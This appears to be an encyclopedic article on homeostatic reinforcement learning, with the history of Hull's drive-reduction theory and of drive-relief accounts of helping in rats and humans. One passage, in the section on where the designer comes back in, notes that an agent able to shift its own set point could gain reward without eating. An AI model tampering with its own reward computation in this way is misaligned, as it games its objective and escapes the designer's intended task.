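# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and the coupling of one agent's needs to another's

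## Set points, drives and rewards

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of motivation, and a method for building artificial agents, in which reward comes from the state of the agent's own body. The agent has internal variables, such as energy level or temperature, each with a target value. Whatever brings the variables closer to their targets is rewarding, and whatever pushes them away is punishing. The mathematical version in use today comes from *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), which combines the drive-reduction theory of Clark Hull, a psychologist of the 1940s, with the modern mathematics of learning from reward. More recently, some researchers have added a second agent's bodily needs to the calculation, so that the first agent is also rewarded when the second recovers. They propose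 this as a basis for artificial empathy.

### Homeostasis and the set point

Homeostasis is the process that keeps a living body within the limits it needs to function. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926, building on the work of the Frenchman Claude Bernard, who had argued in the previous century that a stable internal environment frees an animal from changes in the world outside. Billman (2020) explains in *Homeostasis* that Cannon chose the Greek *hómoios*, meaning "similar", over the word for "same" because he wanted a term for conditions that may vary a little.

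*Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) describes Cannon's account of blood sugar, in which the body keeps the level within a range rather than at one particular value. Cannon put the normal range at 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above 130, the liver and muscles store some of the surplus as glycogen, and below 70, the body turns more glycogen back into sugar. Serious symptoms appear only at around 45, so Cannon called the band between 45 and 70 a margin of safety.

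The idea of a single target value came from engineering. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the target on its dial, called the set point, and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. Engineers call this correction negative feedback. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, made negative feedback their general explanation of purposeful behaviour. Physiologists adopted both ideas, and many of their textbooks now treat the set point as part of the definition of homeostasis.

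Researchers disagree about whether bodies contain set points. The physiologist Romanovsky, one of the critics Bechtel and Bich discuss, argues that the brain region long regarded as the body's thermostat does not compare the current temperature with a target. He thinks body temperature settles where several independent processes balance, so he considers "balance point" a better name. Other physiologists keep "set point" as a metaphor, meaning that the body behaves as if it had a target temperature. Most of those who believe in set points accept that they can change. During a fever, for example, the body defends a higher temperature than usual, which is why a feverish person shivers and reaches for another blanket.

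Keramati and Gutkin answer the balance-point view by arguing that if a system settles at some value, one can always write down a function that is lowest at that value. The value then acts as a set point, whether or not any part of the body stores it. That seems good enough for a model of behaviour, but it differs from Cannon's view in one way. If a modeller puts the set point for blood sugar at 100, a reading of 110 counts as a small need, where Cannon saw ordinary variation. The dispute over set points hardly arises for artificial agents, because a programmer specifies the value, but it matters again when a researcher wants to apply a simulation result to animals.

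Deviation is the distance between a variable's current value and its set point. For example, if the set point for energy is 1.0, an agent at 0.7 has a deviation of 0.3. An overfed agent at 1.3 is above the set point by the same amount, so its deviation is also 0.3.

### From deviation to drive

A body has more than one variable to regulate, and an agent can usually do only one thing at a time. Walking to a pond to drink, for example, relieves thirst but burns energy. Judging whether the walk leaves the agent better or worse off requires a common scale for the two changes. Drive, written D, provides that scale as a single non-negative number that summarizes how far all the agent's variables deviate from their set points. Hull's older use of the word was less exact and referred to the motivating state that a need produces.

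A simple way to compute drive is to square each deviation and add the squares. An agent that is 0.3 short of energy and 0.1 away from its temperature target has a drive of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula that includes this one as a special case, but they and later writers want drive to have the same basic shape. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, list two requirements: drive must be at its minimum when every variable is at its set point, and it must rise steadily with distance from there. With two variables, drive can be pictured as the surface of a bowl above a flat floor. The agent's internal state is a point on the floor, the drive is the height of the surface above that point, and the set point is directly below the lowest part of the bowl.

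Squaring gives large deviations disproportionate weight. A deviation of 0.1 gives a drive of 0.01, and a deviation three times as large gives a drive nine times as large. This is reasonable for a body, because being slightly hungry all week is better than starving for one day. Adding the squares also sets how much each need counts relative to the others. There is no natural answer to how many degrees of cold equal one missed meal, so in the model the answer depends on the units chosen for temperature and energy.

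### Learning from reward

A thermostat is already wired to the boiler it switches on when the temperature falls below the set point, but an animal has to find out how to meet its needs. Keramati and Gutkin argue that classical feedback models of homeostasis stop at a simple corrective command, such as "go eat", and don't explain how an animal turns that command into a plan for getting food in an uncertain, changing world. Reinforcement learning theory covers this step.

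In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do by trial and error. The agent might be a simulated animal in a field, with food to the east and a pond to the west. At each step it is in some *state*, which includes where it stands and what it can see. It takes an *action*, such as moving east or eating, then receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative, and enters a new state. In the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the agent starts out knowing the possible states and actions, and must determine what to do from its observations and rewards.

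What the agent learns is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. A good policy has to look further ahead than the next reward, since the steps towards the food pay nothing in themselves. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an immediate reward of 0.05 counts in full, while the same reward two steps later counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04. The closer γ is to 0, the less weight the agent gives to later rewards.

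In many versions of the method, the agent learns by estimating the expected return from each action in each state. After it acts, it compares what it got with what it expected and moves the estimate part of the way towards the new evidence. Because the estimates include future rewards, value spreads backwards from the food to the steps that lead there. After enough trials, the agent walks east when it is hungry, although walking east was never itself rewarded.

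All of this takes the reward as given. Somebody who builds a chess program decides that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the theory has nothing to say about whether those are the right numbers. For a game that is fine. For an animal it leaves out the main thing one would like to know, namely why food is rewarding in the first place, and Yoshida and colleagues make this the starting point of their case for the homeostatic approach. In the ordinary setting the designer decides in advance which outcomes are good. The homeostatic proposal computes the reward from the agent's body:

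reward = drive before the step − drive after it

The reward is positive when the drive falls and negative when it rises. In this scheme, the value of food depends on what it does to the body of the agent that eats it.

### Three meals

Suppose the agent's energy is 0.3 below its set point, each meal adds 0.1, and drive is the squared deviation. Energy is the only variable, and the agent uses no energy between meals.

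| Meal | Energy before and after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The first meal gives five times as much reward as the third, even though the meals are identical, because food is less rewarding as the need falls. Once the need is gone, eating more gives a negative reward.

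If an agent is d short of its set point and a meal supplies k, the reward is d² − (d − k)², or k(2d − k). The reward increases linearly with the agent's need if the meal size is fixed. If the need is fixed, the reward increases with meal size until k = d, when the meal brings the agent to its set point, and then decreases. An agent that is 0.3 short gets a reward of 0.09 from a meal of 0.3 but no reward from a meal of 0.6, which leaves it as far above the set point as it was below.

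Food loses value with each meal because drive is the square of the deviation. If drive were the deviation itself, each of the first three meals would give the same reward, 0.1, and the fourth would give −0.1. So whether an agent's appetite fades gradually or stops abruptly depends on the curve the modeller picked. Experiments on rats give some reason to prefer a curve on which hunger raises the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin cite studies in which each successive portion takes more lever presses than the last, until the rat gives up, and rats deprived of food hold out longer. This doesn't prove the drive-reduction formula, since older models that just multiply the value of food by the degree of hunger also predict it. Large meals would distinguish the two, because in the older models a bigger meal is always worth more to a hungry animal, whereas on the drive-reduction account a meal can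 be too big.

The rewards for the first three meals add up to 0.09, the drive the agent started with, because each reward is the drive before a step minus the drive after it. Over any stretch of time, the undiscounted rewards therefore sum to the initial drive minus the final drive. While an agent with a fixed reward of 0.05 per meal has a reason to eat for as long as there is food, the homeostatic agent's total reward can't exceed its initial drive. It still has to keep eating, because a real or simulated body uses up energy. If it does nothing and its energy falls from 1.0 to 0.9, the drive rises from 0 to 0.01 and the agent receives a reward of −0.01. Discounting also favors eating sooner. With γ at 0.9, the three meals in a row have a return of about 0.085, which drops to about 0.069 if the agent idles for two steps first, even if idling uses no energy. Keramati and Gutkin prove more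 generally that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

This scheme works only if the agent can tell how hungry it is. Sensing one's own internal variables is called interoception, and in a homeostatic agent it supplies part of the state on which the policy depends. Without it, the agent receives rewards of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 for the three meals of the same food and cannot observe why they differ. Its best estimate is that a meal is worth about 0.03, so it expects 0.03 from the fourth meal and gets −0.01. If it can observe its energy level, it can learn to eat at 0.7 and to leave the food alone at 1.0.

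### Where the designer comes back in

Yoshida and colleagues see an engineering advantage in such an agent because it learns to meet several needs without a reward system defined outside its body. The designer doesn't set the rewards directly, but they still depend on which variables matter, where their set points lie and how steeply drive rises. Evolution presumably settled these for animals, as Keramati and Gutkin suggest, but a person has to choose them for a machine. Instead of writing "a meal is worth 0.05", the designer writes "energy should be 1.0, and count the square of the shortfall", and the value of 0.05 follows from that rule.

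It also matters that the agent cannot change these choices itself. The notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* give the usual rule in reinforcement learning: anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, and the computation of reward always does, because it defines the task. By that rule, the homeostatic agent's body is part of its environment, as are the field and the pond. The agent can change its energy level only by finding food and eating it. If its energy level were 0.7 and it could move its set point from 1.0 to 0.7, its drive would fall from 0.09 to zero and it would receive a reward of 0.09 without eating.

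So far the formula has included only the agent's own body, but it doesn't have to. Drive is a sum of squared distances from set points, and one of those distances can be how far another agent's energy level is from its set point. What happens when the first agent is rewarded for reducing a drive that includes the second agent's deviation, and what consequences does a designer accept by including it?

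## Drive reduction as a theory of learning, 1943 to the 1960s

The formula Keramati and Gutkin published in 2014 rests on a much older claim, that an animal finds an outcome rewarding because the outcome reduces its drive. Clark Hull made this claim central to *Principles of Behavior* in 1943, and his theory of learning dominated American psychology for about a decade. By the 1960s most researchers had abandoned it. Their reasons also bear on the two-agent case, because an agent that gets a reward when its partner recovers depends on the same claim, extended to a second body.

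### Need, drive and habit

In Hull's theory, an animal that goes without food develops a need, which is a shortage of fuel in its tissues. The need produces a drive, hunger, which makes the animal active. Eventually one of its movements gets it food, the hunger subsides, and the connection between the situation and that movement grows stronger. Hull called this strengthening "reinforcement." It makes the animal more likely to repeat the movement the next time it is hungry in the same place.

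Hull tied reinforcement to the drive rather than the need because digestion is slow, as the textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains. Hull thought that only an event soon after a response could strengthen that response. By the time food reaches a rat's cells, the rat has done many things since it pressed the lever, but its hunger starts to fade sooner.

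His name for the connection was a habit. Habit strength, H, starts at zero and grows with the number of reinforced trials, N, by a little less each time:

H = 1 − 10^(−iN)

Here i is the learning speed of the individual animal. Hull put it at 0.0305 in one experiment, which gives a habit strength of 0.30 after 5 reinforcements, 0.50 after 10 and 0.88 after 30. Habits never weaken in this theory. A rat that gives up pressing when the food stops coming has acquired an opposing tendency not to press, but it keeps the old habit.

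A habit produces no behaviour by itself. A rat that has just eaten its fill still knows where the food is, but it doesn't go there. Hull therefore made the tendency to respond, E, the product of drive and habit:

E = D × H

If either drive (D) or habit is zero, the animal does nothing. Brown, who was sympathetic to Hull's theory, explains its implications in the textbook *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961). Drive multiplies every habit equally, so the habits alone determine the direction of behaviour. The source of the drive does not matter, because hunger, thirst, pain and sexual deprivation all contribute to the same D. A response that a rat learned when hungry should therefore also appear when it is thirsty.

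Hull's drive, D, has no set point. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), a later revision of his theory, Hull measured hunger by the hours since the last meal. Drive rises for about three hours, levels off, and rises again to a maximum at around 59 hours. It then declines as starvation weakens the animal, which barely responds by about 100 hours. His D therefore combined the animal's need with its remaining ability to act. The modern D measures only need and keeps rising as the body gets further from its set points.

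### The evidence for multiplying

Hull based the multiplication on two experiments, by S. B. Williams in 1938 and C. T. Perin in 1942. In both, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, with different groups earning from 5 to 90 rewards. The experimenters then stopped giving food and counted how many more times each rat pressed before it gave up, a procedure called extinction. At this stage, Williams's rats had gone 22 hours without food and Perin's had gone 3.

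In both experiments, rats with more training kept pressing longer, but each additional reinforcement added less, much as the habit formula predicts. The hungrier rats pressed more at every level of training, and the difference grew with training, which suggested that drive and habit multiply. If 3 hours without food gives a drive of 2 and 22 hours gives a drive of 5, the two tendencies to respond after 5 reinforcements are 0.6 and 1.5, a gap of 0.9. After 30 reinforcements they are about 1.8 and 4.4, a gap of 2.6. If drive and habit added instead, the gap would be 3 in both cases.

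This is fairly thin support for an equation. It compares one researcher's rats with another's from four years earlier, and it depends on the number of presses being the right measure. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so someone who took the logarithm of the counts could have read the same data as evidence for an additive equation.

The case where drive is close to zero is a cleaner test, because multiplication then predicts almost no response however strong the habit. Koch and Daniel ran this test in 1945. They trained 32 rats to press a bar after 22 hours without food, then let them eat as much as they wanted. The typical rat then pressed only once before pausing for five minutes. This result fits the equation but is hard to reconcile with a single pool of drive, because the rats had also gone without sex, which on Hull's account should have kept D above zero and the rats pressing. Brown,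 who reviews the results, suggests that such well-fed animals mainly wanted to rest.

Multiplying habit strength by drive also leads to the less obvious prediction that more hunger should make an animal do worse at a task if its strongest habit is the wrong one. Brown illustrates the reasoning with Ramond's 1954 experiment, in which rats had twice as many rewarded trials on one bar as on another. If the two habits have strengths of 10 and 5, a drive of 4 produces tendencies of 40 and 20, while a drive of 2 produces tendencies of 20 and 10. The gap is wider at the higher drive, so the hungrier rat should favour the more practised bar more heavily, as Ramond's rats did. If that bar had been the wrong choice, more hunger should have meant more errors.

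A maze experiment by Teel in 1952 was harder to reconcile with Hull's theory. Four groups of rats, after 1, 7, 15 and 22 hours without food, learned which arm of a T-shaped maze held the reward. Teel made each rat run to both sides equally often. All four groups reached eight correct choices in a row equally fast. On Hull's rules, only the rewarded side should have built up a habit, and hunger should have increased that habit's advantage over the other side. Kenneth Spence, Hull's former student, kept Hull's D × H equation by assuming that running to a side strengthens the habit of going there, with or without food. As Brown concedes, Hull would not have accepted this assumption, which gives up the idea that animals learn through drive reduction.

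### Sweetness without food

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby offered it to hungry rats, which drank it in preference to water and learned to choose the arm of a maze that contained it. Hull's theory implied that the rats should not have learned, since saccharin could not have relieved their need for food.

Hull's followers could reply that rats may have learned to find sweetness reinforcing. His postulates allow a neutral stimulus to become a reinforcer if it regularly accompanies reinforcement, and sweetness has accompanied nourishment since a rat's first milk. But a learned preference should fade once the sweet liquid has failed to nourish the rat often enough, and Sheffield and Roby's hungry rats kept responding. In a later experiment, rats that had saccharin available for 165 consecutive days showed no decline in their preference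 for it.

Another defence is that saccharin does affect the body. *Conditioned Hypoglycemia*, a study from McMaster University, found that drinking it lowers a rat's blood sugar. The proposed explanation is that sweet tastes have always come before sugar, so the body learns to start clearing sugar from the blood as soon as the rat tastes something sweet. The response disappeared in rats that had long access to saccharin, but not in rats that had long access to glucose. This does little to help Hull, because a drop in blood sugar ought to make a rat hungrier if it has any effect on hunger, and the rat would then be working for something that increases its need. And if the rats in the two experiments were alike, their bodies stopped reacting to saccharin as a sign of sugar while their liking for it persisted.

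Sheffield concluded that the reward lies in the act of eating or drinking itself. He and two colleagues supported this in 1951 by showing that male rats learned to run to a female even though the experimenters always separated the pair before ejaculation. If anything, this should have left the males with more drive than before. P. T. Young, who had worked on taste and pleasure since the 1910s, went further. *Ingestive Classics*, a commentary series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, quotes his view that animals seek "foods which they like rather than foods which they need". He held that a need can influence eating by changing what an animal likes, but doesn't control it directly.

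Young's view easily explains the saccharin result but not why animals like sweet things. Keramati and Gutkin later connected this liking to need by proposing that an animal uses a food's taste to estimate how much the food will reduce its drive.

### Milk in the stomach

In 1952, Neal Miller, a colleague of Hull's at Yale, and Marion Kessen tested whether nutrition can reward without taste, using rats that had a tube into the stomach. In a T-shaped maze, the rats received milk through the tube if they went to one side and salt water if they went to the other. The rats learned to choose the milk side without tasting the milk. Rats that drank the milk normally learned faster.

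The first finding supports Hull against the view that reward depends only on taste. Milk by mouth may have been the better reward because it reduced drive more, so the second finding doesn't necessarily show an effect of taste. In Miller's group, M. Kohn had given hungry rats 14 cubic centimetres of enriched milk, either by mouth or straight into the stomach, and then measured how hard they worked for more food. Milk in the stomach reduced their hunger almost at once, and milk by mouth reduced it further. A second experiment measured how much milk the rats went on to drink and gave the same pattern.

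This is probably the best evidence that drive-reduction theory ever had, because the experimenters measured the fall in hunger separately from the learning it was supposed to explain. Later work strengthened the finding. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment by Garvin Holman, who let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then immediately infused liquid food into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour, although the solution itself contained no calories. Fuel delivered by other routes doesn't always have this effect, however. Sclafani points out that when Le Magnen injected a strong glucose solution into rats' abdominal cavities in 1959, they learned to avoid the accompanying flavour, perhaps because the injection hurt.

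### Rewards with no obvious need behind them

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain, which, unlike saccharin, doesn't resemble food or anything else in a rat's natural life. They placed electrodes in the rats' brains and wired them to a lever, so that each press delivered a short burst of current. With the electrode in certain areas, rats pressed repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. The rats soon stopped pressing when Olds and Milner turned off the current.

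Miller's laboratory had already found that animals learn to switch off stimulation in some parts of the brain. Drive-reduction theorists liked that result because they could treat the current as a kind of pain and its end as relief. In Olds and Milner's experiment, however, rats switched the current on. According to the commentary in SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, the neuroscience of reinforcement had been largely theoretical before this experiment, which gave reward a location in the brain.

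Two experiments of 1962, one by Margules and Olds and the other by Hoebel and Teitelbaum, made it difficult for a follower of Hull to argue that the current suppressed some drive the experimenter didn't know about. At some sites in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, the current made well-fed rats eat, and rats pressed a lever to receive it at those same sites. If the current makes a rat hungry and the rat works to get it, the reward can't be a reduction of hunger. This direct evidence counted against Hull, though not conclusively, since an electrode excites everything near its tip and might start hunger and reward by separate routes.

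Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys raised the problem without surgery. In 1950 he gave two rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six fastenings. There was no food inside it, and they got none for solving it. They learned to take it apart anyway, and were still doing so late in a ten-hour session in which the experimenter repeatedly reassembled it. In a companion study with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer, adding food to the puzzle tended to disrupt the monkeys' performance.

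Harlow and his colleagues described this as a manipulation drive, keeping the term "drive" but little of the theory behind it. Hunger has a cause that experimenters can control, hours without food, and an effect they can observe, eating. The only evidence for a manipulation drive was that monkeys manipulated things. Myers and Miller reported a similar result in 1954. They tested whether a compartment where rats had often been hungry could later arouse a drive in rats that had eaten, as a place where rats have received shocks arouses fear. Well-fed rats did learn to press a bar that let them out of the compartment, but so did rats with no previous training there. Myers and Miller attributed the learning to exploration.

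### From needs to drive stimuli

Hull responded to some of these results by revising his theory. In the final version, published in 1952, reinforcement required only a reduction in the sensations that accompany a drive, which he called drive stimuli, and not a reduction in the need or the drive itself. Easing the stomach contractions a hungry animal feels, or the dry mouth a thirsty one feels, could therefore strengthen a response. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* traces the change partly to the saccharin work by Sheffield and his colleagues, but Hull's 1949 postulates, which he finished before the saccharin paper appeared, already defined reinforcement by a drop in the "receptor discharge characteristic of a need".

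In the new version of the theory, saccharin solution is rewarding because it fills the stomach, which eases hunger contractions. But water fills the stomach just as well, and rats prefer saccharin. To explain that preference, a defender of the theory had to suppose that sweetness reduces some other sensation, which nobody could measure except by observing that rats like saccharin.

Hull also had to change the role of reward size. In 1943 he had held that a bigger drop in drive strengthens a habit more. This was hard to reconcile with experiments Leo Crespi had published in 1942, in which rats accustomed to 64 food pellets slowed down immediately when the reward dropped to 16, and rats accustomed to 4 sped up sharply when it rose to 16. Because habits never weaken in Hull's theory, they couldn't explain the sudden slowdown. Hull therefore added a factor, K, for incentive, which depends on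 the amount of food and affects how vigorously an animal responds. Reward size no longer affected how much the animal learned, as long as it received some reinforcement. Modern homeostatic reinforcement learning is closer to the 1943 version, because a larger reduction in drive gives the agent a larger reward to learn from.

By 1949 the equation had five factors:

E = D × V × K × J × H

V stands for the intensity of the stimulus that triggers the response. J shrinks exponentially as the delay before the reward grows, so it has the same mathematical form as the discount factor in reinforcement learning. The complete system had eighteen postulates, many with constants that had to be estimated from data. The last postulate allows those constants to differ between species, between individuals, and within one individual as its physiological state changes. This is biologically plausible, but it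 makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can attribute a failed prediction to a constant, an unnoticed drive, a competing habit or a sensation that nobody can measure.

Hull had wanted a theory that was easy to test. The encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L* quotes his remark in 1943 that a clear formulation, even a wrong one, leads to the truth faster than a "pussyfooting statement which might be more difficult to convict of falsity". The early theory did well by that standard, since it was clear enough for experiments with rats and saccharin to count against it. The repairs made it hard to test. In 1961 Brown still thought it was probably the most useful theory of motivation available, and that no other had generated as much experimental work. He also gave serious attention to rival theories without drives, in which a hungry rat behaves differently from a well-fed one because hunger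 is one of the cues it has learned to respond to. The idea of drive reduction persisted elsewhere, including in explanations of why animals and people help one another.

### Ashby's homeostat

While psychologists argued about what reinforces a habit, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that kept its variables within limits without reinforcement. He introduced it in 1948 and described it fully in *Design for a Brain* in 1952. The machine had four units, each with a magnetic needle that was supposed to stay near the middle of its range. Each unit sent current to the others, so a disturbance to one needle could move all four.

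When a needle swung too far, a rotary switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which changed how that unit reacted to the other units. If the needle was still out of range, the switch moved again. Once all four needles had settled, the switches stopped moving. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two needles together, the switches would usually reach new settings at which the needles settled again.

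The homeostat received no reward and kept no record of which settings had worked. It stopped changing its settings when its variables were back within limits. Four switches with 25 positions each have 390,625 combinations, and with many more units a blind search would take impossibly long. A reward that rises as the variables get closer to their targets lets a learner identify improvements before it has found a complete solution. The homeostat also could not anticipate trouble, because its settings changed only after a needle had gone out of range.

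### The facts a revived theory has to explain

Anyone who wanted to bring drive reduction back after the 1960s had three kinds of evidence to deal with.

- **Taste without nutrition.** Hungry rats learn for saccharin and don't tire of it, so some of the reward must arrive with the taste, before the body's energy supply has changed. Yet rats also learn for milk they never taste, so a theory that replaced need with taste would fail too.
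- **Reward without need.** Rats press levers for electric current and monkeys take puzzles apart. Either these animals regulate something besides food, water and the other familiar needs, in which case the theorist must find a way to measure it that doesn't rely on the behaviour in question, or drive reduction is only one source of reward among several.
- **Action before need arises.** Hull's cycle begins with deprivation, but animals often act earlier. A rat's body starts to clear sugar from the blood before any sugar has arrived, and a rat that has received shocks runs at the warning signal. Hull could explain the running by treating fear as a learned drive, but Myers and Miller found no equivalent for hunger. An animal that eats before it runs short needs some way for the drive it expects later to influence what it does now.

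## Helping explained as relief of one's own distress, 1962 to 2016

While experimenters were giving up drive reduction as a general theory of learning, other psychologists were using a similar idea to explain helping. On this account, one individual's suffering causes an unpleasant state in a witness, who helps in order to end that state. The sufferer benefits, but the helper has the same kind of motive as a hungry rat pressing a lever for food.

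### Rats and a hoist

Rice and Gainer (1962), in *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat*, hung a rat in a harness from a motorised hoist. It usually squealed and wriggled, and if it didn't, the experimenters prodded it with a sharp pencil until it did. A second rat, behind a clear panel, could press a bar that lowered the first one to the floor. Other rats had the same bar, but the hoist held a block of Styrofoam instead of a rat.

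Half of the 40 rats had earlier learned to press the bar to avoid electric shocks. Rice and Gainer had then switched off the shocks and waited until these rats stopped pressing. Each of the four groups had ten rats, which spent five ten-minute sessions in the box.

| Mean presses per rat | Rat on the hoist | Block on the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier shock training | 14.7 | 0.8 |
| No training | 17.6 | 5.4 |

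Rats that faced a block ignored the bar or soon lost interest in it, while those that faced another rat tended to press more as the trials went on. Curiosity about the bar can't explain that difference, and the earlier shock training can't either, because the untrained rats pressed most. The help was still modest. If each press put the suspended rat on the floor for 15 seconds, as it had the block in training, even the untrained rats' partners spent about 45 of their 50 minutes in the air.

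Rice and Gainer defined altruism as behaviour that relieves another animal's distress, which leaves open why the helper acts. They admitted that distress calls might distress the rat that heard them. They noticed that when a quiet partner squeaked, the other rat often pressed the bar promptly.

In 1963 J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley exposed rats to recorded squeals and white noise instead of a suffering rat. The rats pressed a bar to stop either sound. Since white noise doesn't signal another rat's distress, a rat that turned it off was presumably seeking quiet. Pressing the bar in the earlier experiment also brought quiet, because the suspended rat calmed down once it reached the floor. A rat with no interest in its partner's welfare would therefore have had a reason to press. Lavery and Foley didn't prove that this was the only reason, but after their result the number of presses could no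 longer count as evidence of any other motive.

A squeal may simply be unpleasant to hear, as the hiss is, or it may frighten the listening rat because it signals another rat's fear. Psychologists call the second process emotional contagion. Only contagion involves sensitivity to the partner, but in both cases the rat presses to improve its own state.

### The cheapest way to feel better

The best-known human version of this explanation came from a field experiment. In 1969 Irving Piliavin, Judith Rodin and Jane Piliavin staged collapses on New York subway trains. Passengers helped in 62 of 65 trials when the man who collapsed had a cane, but in only 19 of 38 when he smelled of alcohol and carried a bottle.

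The researchers proposed that an emergency arouses bystanders, that the arousal is unpleasant, and that people choose the response that reduces it with the least disadvantage to themselves. A passenger can help, fetch someone else, move to another carriage, or decide that the man is to blame for his own condition. Helping a drunk man is more unpleasant and possibly dangerous, and few people will blame a passenger who doesn't help, so the other responses become more attractive. Jane Piliavin and others developed this into the arousal and cost-reward model.

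Suppose watching a stranger suffer causes an onlooker 5 points of distress, helping takes 3 points of effort and walking away takes 1. Both acts end the distress, so the onlooker comes out 2 points ahead by helping and 4 ahead by leaving. If the doors are shut and leaving takes 4 points of effort, helping becomes the better choice, even though the onlooker's distress and the victim's need are the same as before.

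Robert Cialdini's negative-state relief model, which he began to develop in the 1970s, broadened the motive for helping to include relief from any bad mood. He argued that most people learn as children that helping feels good, so an unhappy adult may help someone as a way to cheer up. In a 1973 experiment, he and two colleagues found that people who had ruined a student's data, or had watched someone else do it, volunteered for more work on behalf of another person. People who had received money or praise in the meantime did not, presumably because they already felt better. In Cialdini's model, a pleasant surprise can therefore satisfy the helper's motive, whereas the Piliavins' model requires an end to the distress that the victim caused.

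### What would count as altruism

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, thought that people sometimes help for the other person's sake and that experiments could show it. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define altruism as a motivational state whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, and egoism as one whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. A goal is ultimate if the person wants it for itself and not as a means to something else. By this definition, someone who comforts a crying child to relieve their own distress is egoistic, even if they believe they are doing it for the child.

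Batson and Shaw argue that altruists can enjoy succeeding without helping for the sake of the enjoyment, contrary to an old objection. Even if reaching a goal always brings pleasure, the pleasure need not have been the goal. They also argue that altruism doesn't require sacrifice, so even a hug can be altruistic, while a hero's death can be egoistic if the hero was seeking glory.

Helping usually benefits both the helper and the person helped, so we can't tell from a single act which benefit the helper wanted. Batson and Shaw compare this to solving one equation with two unknowns. In their example, Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she invites John instead. Since she chose John once she no longer needed Frank to get to the concert,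 Frank can infer that she had wanted the concert and not him.

Batson's experiments applied this reasoning to distress. If people help only to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can get relief by leaving. If they want the other person to be better off, being able to leave easily shouldn't matter, because leaving doesn't help that person.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

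Batson and four colleagues published two experiments in 1981. In the first, 44 female students each watched a young woman, Elaine, over what they believed was closed-circuit television. Elaine was actually an actress on videotape, pretending to do a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. She reacted badly from the start, and after the second trial she said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. An assistant then suggested that the student watching might be willing to trade places with her.

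The experimenters varied how easily a student could leave. Half had learned beforehand that they would watch only the first two trials, so they could refuse to help and leave. The others expected to watch all the remaining trials, up to a total of ten. The experimenters also showed students a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests either closely matched their own or differed from them, and expected students to feel more concern for her when she was similar.

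A second experiment, with 48 women, focused more directly on the emotions. Before watching Elaine, each student took an inert capsule she believed was a drug with a side effect. The experimenters told some students that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they could attribute any tenderness to the capsule, and their uneasiness seemed to be their reaction to Elaine. Others were told that it would make them uneasy, so their tenderness seemed to come from Elaine's plight. Batson called the uneasy reaction *personal distress*, which includes alarm and upset, and the tender one *empathic concern*, which also includes sympathy and compassion.

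| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Leaving was easy | Leaving was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, dissimilar Elaine | 18% | 64% |
| Experiment 1, similar Elaine | 91% | 82% |
| Experiment 2, personal distress | 33% | 75% |
| Experiment 2, empathic concern | 83% | 58% |

As the Piliavins' model predicts, most students who felt mainly distress helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and most left when they could. Students who felt concern offered to take the shocks even when they were free to go. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the drop from 83 to 58 per cent in the last row amounts to three students. The contrast in the "easy" column is much larger, and it appeared in both experiments. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a psychology magazine article, counts more than half a dozen experiments built on this reasoning, in which people with little empathic concern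 consistently helped less when escape was easy.

The experiments are therefore consistent with the relief theory for many people, but not for everyone. Concerned students helped at a high rate even when they could leave, which doesn't fit a simple wish to stop watching. A purely egoistic account would have to include some form of distress that leaving wouldn't relieve.

### Sadness that outlasts the exit

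Cialdini proposed that someone who sympathises with Elaine becomes sad and would stay sad after leaving the laboratory, whereas helping her might restore the person's mood. Being able to leave easily would then make little difference to whether such people helped, even if they cared only about how they felt.

In 1987, Cialdini and his colleagues tested whether empathising people help to relieve their own sadness. In one experiment, some participants who had been imagining Elaine's feelings received unexpected money or praise before anyone asked them to help. In another, participants took a placebo that they believed would temporarily keep their mood from changing. Empathising participants helped less when their mood had already improved or when they thought that helping couldn't improve it. Cialdini's group concluded that these participants had been helping to relieve their own sadness.

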